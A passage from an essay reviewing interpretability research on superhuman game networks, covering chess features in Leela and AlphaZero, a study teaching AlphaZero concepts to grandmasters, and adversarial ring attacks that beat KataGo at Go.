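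Part of the mismatch may come from the threshold the researchers used. They count a feature as active only if it exceeds 10% of its maximum activation. If a feature responds to an ordinary skewer below that level, they count a miss, and any response above it to something irrelevant is a false positive, even if the response is weak.

### Features from a network that predicts people

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on a network called MAIA-3. They report that many features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and that others capture less familiar patterns. Some features made no sense from the positions that activated them most strongly, but became clear once the researchers saw which squares they were active on. To avoid cherry-picking, they show the first 20 features from each layer, which is close to a random sample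 because the order of features is arbitrary.

MAIA-3 learned to predict the moves of human players on Lichess, and it is right 57.1% of the time. To do this, it needs to represent what people notice, so it would probably represent forks and pins even if superhuman programs didn't use them. Monroe and colleagues call their interpretability results preliminary.

The paper also describes a second network of the same basic design that learned from games Leela played against itself. Researchers could train similar dictionaries on both networks and compare their features. Features that overlap on clear positions but follow the results more closely in Leela's network would be candidates for refined concepts, while useful features found only in Leela's network would be candidates for machine-only concepts. The two networks have 79 million and 191 million parameters, so a fair comparison would need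 networks of matching size.

### A mate in one that the network nearly misses

The main case study in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* is a position in which White can checkmate in one move. The queen on h3, protected by the bishop on d3, takes the pawn on h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

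The researchers found three attention units, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from d3 to h7. Blocking that connection in all three lowered the probability of the mate to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each unit's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this also pushes the activations in the opposite direction, perhaps into a state that no real position produces.

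Another unit marks squares that an opposing rook defends. Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend the pawn on h7, because a knight on g7 is in the way. When the researchers copied the unit's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook did defend the pawn, the network's probability for the mate fell to 9.32%. This is convincing evidence that the unit represents defence by an opposing rook, because the network should be less likely to choose the mate if the pawn is defended.

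They then traced BT4's failure to favour the mate to White's own pawn on g2. Removing the pawn raised the mate's probability to 91.7%, and leaving it on the board but switching off the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. They concluded that BT4 gives too much weight to defence, choosing a cautious continuation over an immediate win because the pawn makes the queen and king look secure.

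There is strong evidence that the pawn matters but weaker evidence for why. Switching off the pawn feature reduced a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%, which the researchers take to mean that the queen no longer looked protected. But steering against the queen-exchange feature raised the mate's probability by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 62 from switching off the pawn feature. Making g7 look exposed to a rook attack lowered the probability of the pawn capture by only about three points. Other mechanisms must therefore produce most of the effect. The network may also favor the mate only because the pawn capture is a bad move once the g2 pawn is gone.

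The researchers chose this case and the paper's other examples, and BT4 almost never fails at mate in one. In another position, BT4's first choice was a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that kept White's advantage. The paper suggests that even its player rated above 2100 might prefer a more natural developing move. The features behind the sacrifice still had familiar descriptions: it opens a file for a rook, prepares a queen check on f7 and helps develop a bishop. If these descriptions are right, this is a case of recombination, in which the network weighed ordinary considerations better and so found a move that strong amateurs may miss.

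BT4 also evaluates rival moves fairly separately. On average, its two top-ranked moves share only about 13 of their 100 most influential features. To explain why the network ranked one move above the other, a researcher therefore has to understand two largely different sets of features.

### Looking ahead inside the network

Some of the network's computations concern future positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied an older Leela network, also without search. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook mates on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's moves separately.

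To see where the network stores information about the third move, the researchers changed a small detail of the board, such as adding or removing a piece, in ways that affected Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. Doing this in layer 10 to the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would lower a 50% probability to 13%. For the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the average reduction would lower 50% only to about 37%.

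They also found that one attention head, a unit that determines how much each square draws on every other, often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero, one of roughly 1.5 million in the network, would lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe that started from the first move's destination predicted the third move's with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy.

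Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, and their puzzles are much harder than typical positions. The effects they measured were also weaker in puzzles where Black's reply doesn't land on the same square as White's first move. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the same network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position. The dictionary results are consistent with these findings. In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice, Lin and colleagues found features for a rook attack already active on h4.

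Look-ahead makes the refinement claim harder to test. Suppose a variable inside the network marks a king as unsafe because the network has calculated a mating attack. The variable will predict the game's result better than a player's impression of the pawns around the king, so a researcher could easily mistake it for a sharper concept of king safety. But the advantage would come from calculation, which good players also do, though less reliably.

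### Solutions that the last layers discard

A chess network can rank the correct move first in a middle layer and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues read a move from each layer of the network that Jenner's team had studied. For each layer, they switched off everything that later layers add and passed the result to the policy output. They found many puzzles where the network dropped the correct move in this way, and they call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them with a filter like the one Jenner's team used.

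In 87.3% of the puzzles the network fails to solve, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Look-ahead still seems to work in these puzzles. The square where the third move lands is again unusually important, and a probe identifies it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97.0% of cases, the network's value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network prefers.

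The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, because the moves favoured by late layers do more for the player's own safety and less for an attack. They tested this by steering the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, as measured by Stockfish 8's formula. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

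This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but with steering the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices, so making a network more aggressive should help even when it has no forgotten solution to recover.

Leela's training search does not favor this caution in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on them, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so a network trained on these positions would have learned to play it. They suggest that caution is right in most training games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. If so, the network contains both an exact calculation and a blunt rule of thumb, and the rule of thumb determines its move. A person who understood every feature up to the middle layers would wrongly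 expect the sacrifice. Forgotten puzzles occur in several Leela networks, though the steering experiments cover only one.

The full program mostly corrects these mistakes, because its search plays out the sacrifice and finds that it works. It would also hardly ever miss a mate in one, because the search scores checkmate exactly without using the network. Leela is superhuman with this search. Without it, the network in the look-ahead studies is rated between 2100 and just over 2600 on Lichess, depending on the test, while Monroe and colleagues put the strongest people at around 3000. BT4 is stronger, but Lin and colleagues claim only grandmaster level for it. Their dictionaries therefore describe the concepts of a very good player, and would not include any distinction that emerges only when the search combines thousands of evaluations.

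## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters

A player learning from a chess program's search normally sees only the moves it recommends. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used the search to find distinctions inside AlphaZero's network. They selected the ones that seemed learnable and new, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. This is the most direct attempt so far to test whether people can learn a superhuman system's concepts.

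### From a choice of moves to a concept vector

The method starts with positions that AlphaZero learned to handle late in its training. Schut (2025) explains in her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, that the team had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of openings. They compared the final version's policy with that of a version 75 Elo points weaker, and kept 3,974 positions where the two preferred different moves. Both versions were stronger than any human player, so the differences between them are a good place to look for knowledge that people don't have.

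For each position, the team compared the line of moves AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They used only pairs that differed clearly in value or in how often the search visited them. If two lines are about equally good, AlphaZero may have picked one arbitrarily, and then no concept explains the choice.

Suppose that AlphaZero chose its line because the positions along it have more of some quality, such as active pieces. A direction in the activations that represents this quality should then give higher scores along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. To find the simplest such direction, Schut and colleagues solve this problem:

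min ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t, j) for all t and j

Here v is the concept vector, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Minimising this sum pushes most of the entries to zero. z⁺(t) is the activations in one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) is the activations in the same layer after t moves of a rejected line that branches off at move j. The lines are five or ten moves long, counting each side's moves separately. If AlphaZero chose its line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

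Taken literally, the problem has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum. A working version needs a margin, such as v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ + 1. For example, if a layer's three neurons have activations (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one, the solution with this margin is (0, 0, −⅓). It uses only the third neuron because that one differs most between the lines.

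The real layers are much larger. Layer 19, the last one before the network splits into policy and value, has 16,384 activations, while a single position gives at most a few dozen inequalities. Many different vectors satisfy all of these inequalities, and the one with the smallest sum may depend on an incidental feature of that position. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some or many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position.

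The method works for concepts that people have labelled. Schut and colleagues report in the 2023 preprint that, at layer 19, the inequalities held on new positions 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's terms. A random direction would satisfy about half of them. When they pushed the activations along the vector for a strategic theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, which is good evidence that the network uses these directions. The unlabelled vectors had to pass two other tests.

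### Teaching a weaker network

A vector passes the first test if another network can learn the concept from examples. For each vector, the team searched AlphaZero's games for more positions, which they call prototypes, in which the chosen line scores higher than a rejected one. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes by minimising the sum of KL(π_t(x), π_s(x)). Here π_t(x) and π_s(x) are the final version's and the student's move probabilities in position x, and KL measures how far apart they are. They then counted how often the two versions chose the same move in prototypes that the student had not seen.

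This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing a student, so it doesn't show that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. Presumably, for most vectors, no saved version of AlphaZero disagreed with the final version often enough to be the student. If so, even fairly early versions could handle the positions that most of the vectors picked out.

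The student learned the remaining concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it agreed with the final version of AlphaZero as often as a network that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

Some of this improvement had little to do with the particular concept. Students trained on prototypes also got better at random positions, and they improved more on them than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes are apparently good training material for chess in general. A better measure of whether a student has learned a concept is how much more it improves on that concept's prototypes than on other positions, and Schut and colleagues report that students did improve more on the prototypes.

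A network student is also a doubtful stand-in for a person. Unlike a grandmaster, it has the same design as its teacher and went through the same early training, so it may already have most of what it needs to represent the concept.

### Novelty and rank

The second test is whether a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. The team ran 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. For both sets, they used singular value decomposition, a standard method that lists the main directions in which the activations vary. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector v from the first k directions of each set. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

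novelty = min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²

The h's are the directions from human games, the a's are those from AlphaZero's games, and the weights β and γ make each error as small as possible. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1. If the main human direction is (1, 0), it can reproduce the 0.6 but not the 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's is (0, 1), the error is 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.28. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the original vectors passed both tests.

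A positive score is only weak evidence that people lack a concept. The vectors come from AlphaZero's own games, so we should expect directions from those games to fit the vectors better than directions from human games, even for concepts that people know well. A strong player may also understand a plan that seldom arises in human games because opponents avoid the positions that allow it. The human directions describe what AlphaZero's network computes when it processes human games, which may be quite different from what the players were thinking.

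The novelty test tends to discard refined versions of human concepts. If AlphaZero has a sharper concept of king safety, that concept should be active throughout the human games, since every game has two kings. The human directions should then reconstruct it well, and it would probably fail the test. The absence of refined concepts from the results is therefore weak evidence of how many AlphaZero has.

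To decide which layers to search, the team had already compared the two sets of games as a whole. They calculated the rank of each set's activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations span.

| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 (value) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 (value) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
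| Layer 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. On this reading, the 412 extra directions at layer 19 suggest that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack.

However, rank is a poor way to count concepts. One concept can take up several directions, and a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Rank can also rise without any new concept. Suppose a network has one neuron for a white pawn on h5, one for a white king that hasn't castled, and one that is active only when both are true. If human games contain positions with either but never both, the activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the rank is 2. If AlphaZero's games also contain positions with both, they add (1, 1, 1), and the rank rises to 3, even though the network has the same three concepts.

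The team considered whether AlphaZero's positions might simply be more varied. They ruled this out because the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games than for human ones. But in the pawn-and-king example, the input rank is 2 for both sets, so comparing input ranks would miss the difference. The extra directions at layer 19 may mean only that AlphaZero reaches combinations of familiar elements that people rarely reach.

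### What the grandmasters learned

The four participants, thanked by name in the preprint, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already reviewed AlphaZero's games for the probing study by McGrath's team, so at least one of the four knew its style well.

Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four concepts, with a different set of concepts for each person. They first spent two hours looking for the best move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each concept. They then had an hour to study AlphaZero's solutions, which were lines from its search with no verbal explanation. Finally, they spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments showed no faulty reasoning.

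| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version gives 7 of 15 but still lists the improvement as 6 points.)

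The percentages make the changes look larger than they are. The third grandmaster solved two more puzzles than before and the fourth solved one more. Over all 13 concepts, the grandmasters solved 11 more puzzles than before, or 0.85 per concept. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would put the improvement about seven standard errors above zero. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If eight changes are positive, two are negative, three are zero and they add up to 11, the standard error is at least 0.32, so the improvement is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The improvement is probably not just luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

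The cause of the improvement is harder to establish because the study had no control group. The team assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, but there were so few that the second set could easily have been less difficult. The grandmasters may also have learned something general about AlphaZero, for instance that its answer is often a quiet move that looks wrong at first. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. That is a fair point, but the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play is probably easier to learn from a dozen unlabelled puzzles than three separate concepts are.

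A control group could separate these explanations. Some grandmasters would study AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles for unrelated concepts and then take the same final test as the others. If they improved just as much, the particular concepts would not have mattered. The team ran a similar comparison for the network students but not for the grandmasters.

The grandmasters may also have learned more than their scores show. In the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters had learned the concept but still trusted their usual strategies more.

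Matching AlphaZero's move is also different from playing well. In one puzzle, AlphaZero pushes a pawn to g4, which forces a draw. The grandmaster called g4 "practically definitely a wrong move", objecting that other moves also draw without risk and leave the opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to prefer those moves, since its opponent was equally strong and every draw counted the same. In another drawn position, several moves were about equally good, and Schut and colleagues concede that the position made a poor puzzle.

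### The bishop on g5

In one puzzle from the opening, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead (9.Bg5). Black can chase the bishop away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. Both sides have used an extra move, but the pawn's advance has weakened the black king's position.

Schut and colleagues give one continuation in which this weakness decides the game. After the bishop retreats, Black castles. White's knight takes a knight on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black's other knight then jumps to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six on the usual count.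 White then continues developing pieces instead of attacking immediately. White is better with the black pawn on h6, but the same sacrifice loses if that pawn isn't on h6.

The grandmaster may not have learned the spectacular sacrifice. Black can avoid it, and in AlphaZero's main line Black first exchanges a pair of knights, after which White is slightly better without giving up the queen. In commenting on the solution, the grandmaster doesn't mention the sacrifice, but explains that the pawn on h6 spoils one of Black's plans and gives White's pawns something to attack. Schut and colleagues note that human players already use bishop moves to provoke such weaknesses.

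A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move (21.Qd2) that stops a black knight from advancing, and in some lines it then pushes the pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster had wanted to push a pawn on the other side of the board, and described AlphaZero's pawn push as "not natural".

The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase and two of the four in the last. One solution was a bishop move that tied a black rook to the defence of a pawn before White started play elsewhere. The other was a bishop move that prevented White from advancing a pawn. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, often by improving one's own pieces. That description would fit a lot of good chess, and they admit that it isn't immediately clear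 exactly what the examples have in common.

Going from no correct answers to two is also weak evidence on its own. Over both phases, the grandmasters solved 36% of the puzzles. If they had learned nothing and had a 36% chance of solving each puzzle, we would still expect about one of the 13 concepts to go from no correct answers to at least two.

### A concept that one grandmaster did not learn

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn: accepting a loss of material in return for space and active pieces. In a puzzle from the first phase, before any teaching, White is a pawn down, and the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, advancing the g-pawn (33.g4). The grandmaster therefore already knew the general plan, but missed a quiet queen move later in AlphaZero's line.

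In a puzzle from the final phase, AlphaZero again declines to win back material and advances its a-pawn (18.a4). The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black can reply by moving a rook to c5 to try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero treats the rook as badly placed there and keeps advancing the pawn to break up Black's pawns. It leaves its king in the centre throughout, although most people would want to castle first.

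The grandmaster saw the right move and the right reply, and differed from AlphaZero only on which side would benefit. A better sense of how much a misplaced rook matters compared with a pawn in this type of position would have helped more than a new idea. Four solved puzzles are very few for learning that.

These two cases show that a concept can be easy to locate but hard to explain. Each concept is a vector in a known layer, but even the people who found them had difficulty putting them into words. Four exceptionally strong players may have partly learned the concepts, but after an hour with the solutions they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. The study also didn't test whether these concepts are easier to interpret than human ones. To do so, the team could have taught the same players an equally unfamiliar idea from human chess, in the same way and for the same time.

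### Familiar ideas with different priorities

Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as important in a given position. Human players learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety, and these rules of thumb influence which moves they consider. AlphaZero never learned them. It seems to give less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In one puzzle, White's strongest pieces are all aimed at the black king, and most players would continue the attack. The attack can't break through, so AlphaZero withdraws its queen to c1 and regroups on the opposite side, which is the only way to keep an advantage.

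If this reading is right, most of the concepts in the study are new combinations of ideas that players already have names for. Only the weight given to each idea and the occasions for using it would be unfamiliar. The grandmasters supported this reading when they explained AlphaZero's moves in ordinary chess terms after seeing them.

The team also used regressions to look for links between the new concepts and labelled ones, testing whether the strength of one concept in a position helps predict the strength of another. The concept with the advancing a-pawn is linked positively to rook activity and negatively to king safety, as the puzzles would suggest. But the resulting graph contains 29% of all possible links. Each of its 791 concepts is linked to about 228 others on average, so nearly any new concept would have some familiar neighbours. In support of the graph, Schut reports that a network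 trained on one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones.

The puzzles don't rule out refined concepts, however, because a recombined concept and a sharper one can lead to the same move. When AlphaZero pushes the pawn in front of its own king, it may be accepting a less safe king in return for space, which would be a recombined concept. Or it may have a sharper concept of king safety, in which its network represents the king as safe because Black can't exploit the open lines, while a human player sees only the missing pawn.

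A king-safety probe trained only on clear cases could distinguish the two. If its score drops sharply after the pawn push, AlphaZero is accepting a risk. If the score hardly changes and AlphaZero's king survives, its concept of king safety is probably better than the human one.

The team could also have tested for machine-only concepts, because they had vectors for many labelled concepts in the same layers. They could have taken the part of a new concept's vector that no weighted sum of the labelled vectors can reproduce, and used it to select prototypes. If a student network still learned something from those prototypes, the new concept would contain more than a new weighting of the labelled ones.

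Some of the differences between AlphaZero and the grandmasters may have little to do with concepts. In one position, AlphaZero moves its queen to a1 and keeps the queens on the board although Black threatens an attack. The grandmaster would have worried about that attack, and noted that AlphaZero has a tactical answer to it a few moves later. Schut and colleagues attribute the difference to computing power, which lets AlphaZero take risks that a person can't calculate in time. A player who adopted AlphaZero's priorities but couldn't calculate as well could easily get worse results. A superhuman concept may therefore be useful only to someone who can also calculate like the system that uses it.

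### Learning from moves and learning from internals

The grandmasters saw only positions and recommended lines, much as they would when preparing for a tournament with an ordinary chess program. The team used the concept vectors only to choose the positions. It might have found equally instructive puzzles without using the network's activations, just by looking for positions where AlphaZero and its weaker version choose different moves.

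People had already learned from AlphaZero's moves. In their 2019 book *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analyzed AlphaZero's games and identified habits such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues cite the book but object that viewing the machine through human concepts in this way limits what people can find.

Go players have learned from programs in the same way. The best-known case is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which Schut and colleagues use as their main example of knowledge that only machines have. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would normally have considered it too high. Press reports at the time said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. It could estimate this because part of it had trained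 on human games. The move shows that AlphaGo could depart from human habits and succeed, but it doesn't show that AlphaGo had a concept that people lack. AlphaGo may instead have weighed familiar considerations differently or calculated further ahead.

The effects on later human play are easier to measure. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the expected result of each move with that of the program's choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

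This is much more evidence of improvement than four grandmasters can provide, and it comes from real games. But it doesn't show that the players acquired the programs' concepts. A professional who memorises a program's opening moves will score well when another program judges those moves, even without understanding them. The first players to copy such an opening will also appear to be playing something new. Good play in positions that no program had shown them would be better evidence, and the final phase of the chess study was designed to test for this.

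Neither study shows that looking inside a network helps people learn more than watching it play. To test this, researchers could give one group of players puzzles selected with concept vectors and another group the same number of puzzles selected only because chess programs disagreed about them. Both groups would study the solutions for the same amount of time, then play out new positions against a strong opponent. Their results in these games, rather than their agreement with AlphaZero, would measure what they had learned.

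## Failures of superhuman systems on problems people find easy

AlphaZero and the grandmasters disagreed about positions that are hard for everyone. If a superhuman system's concepts are refined versions of human concepts, the two should still agree on clear cases, so the system shouldn't fail where a beginner succeeds.

Go programs have failed on problems that people find easy. ELF OpenGo, an early example, had trouble with ladders, and KataGo, the strongest open-source program, receives information about ladders as part of its input. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a more serious failure, in which KataGo misjudges whether certain large groups of stones can survive and loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

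### How KataGo loses a large group

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group is captured and removed. A player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is therefore safe, because the opponent can't fill either eye while the other is open. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) explains that such a group, which players call alive, can be lost only if its owner fills an eye. A group without two eyes may still escape by connecting to a living group or capturing some of the stones around it.

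Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network but had no access to its weights, and training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones link up into a ring, which the adversary then surrounds from outside. Until move 189 of one game, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture.

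The adversary kept winning when KataGo searched more. The table gives the amount of search in visits, the number of times the search visits a position before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 128 visits. The adversary ranked as a novice on a public server, and a team member who was new to Go beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

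KataGo's mistake is harder for search to correct than the Leela network's near miss of a mate in one, because the capture can come many moves after the losing move. In each of five positions where KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which the best human players almost never beat. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the trap himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

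### What the network seems to count

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the discussion of a forum post, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. (KataGo is superhuman by the definition used here, since it outperforms the best people in ordinary games.) KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer, information mostly moves between neighbouring points. Wu thinks the network counts a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone and adding each stone's own liberties along the way.

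This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree. Now suppose 20 stones form the edge of a six-by-six square and have three liberties left, each touching a different stone. After 19 steps, a stone with no liberty of its own has received three from each side, or six in total. After 20 more steps it has 12. A group that is about to die therefore appears to have plenty of liberties.

Wu describes two concepts the network could have learned. The correct one is the number of different empty points next to the group. The other is the running total, which is simpler to compute because the network doesn't have to track which points it has already counted. The two agree on almost every group in normal play. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common enough for the network to learn separately. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1%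 of games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn the correct concept.

Defenders of convergence doubted that a learner could learn a slightly wrong version of a good concept, such as a concept of "bird" that excludes ostriches. If Wu is right, KataGo learned such a version because it took less computation than the correct one. One commenter saw this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, since few concepts are as clear as a liberty in Go.

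There is good evidence that the ring matters. Wang and colleagues constructed pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, where only one position has a complete ring. The best moves and the safety of every group are the same in both, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate them very differently. The activations also differ strongly in a few parts of layer 26. The same parts changed when KataGo's developers trained it on positions with rings.

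The evidence for the running total itself is weaker. The team did not alter those activations to see whether KataGo's evaluation would change, and warns that the error may begin in earlier layers. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was right in outline, but had no direct confirmation.

The flaw in KataGo is easy to explain, and Pelrine could predict from the adversary's games alone when KataGo would go wrong. But the flaw is hard to trace inside the network. AlphaZero's concept vectors, by contrast, were easy to locate but hard to explain.

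### Attempts to remove the flaw

Adding examples of rings to KataGo's training did not fix the problem, though it should have if KataGo only lacked examples. In December 2022, its developers began to start a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after more training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games against one of them at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

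*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each defended program. All the attacks in the table use rings. The defended programs had 65,536 visits per move.

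| Defence | Won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training from positions with rings (network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat, since attackers generally needed more computation. But Tseng and colleagues report that the new rings differ from the old ones in ways that hardly matter to a person defending against them. Someone who understands why a ring is in danger can apply the idea to a longer ring or one in another place. The trained networks could not do this reliably, which suggests that they had learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general concept. In *All of polytope's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts under his online name, Wu says this is hard to fix because there are so many different situations involving rings.

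The vision transformer's losses are also evidence against part of Wu's explanation, because a transformer's design doesn't force it to pass totals between neighbours. It may still have learned a similar shortcut, since large rings are just as rare in its training games. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably training by self-play, or deep learning more generally.

They also found an attack that doesn't need a ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search. The network's input includes the forbidden moves, so it had the information to avoid this mistake.

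The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024, and later ones may do better. But *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites KataGo as a superhuman program that an opponent can exploit. No published work seems to have confirmed how the network counts liberties.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

KataGo's failure involves a concept that people have and the network lacks, but there is also evidence that image classifiers use concepts that people lack. It comes from adversarial examples, in which an invisible change to an image alters a classifier's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these examples exploit patterns that help to predict what is in a photograph. Researchers had long treated them as malfunctions.

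"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that gives a number for each image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robust if that average stays above zero after an adversary has changed each image in the most damaging way allowed. For example, suppose two features both have an average of 0.6. If the allowed changes can lower the first feature's average only to 0.5, it is robust. If they can lower the second's to −0.9, it is useful but not robust.

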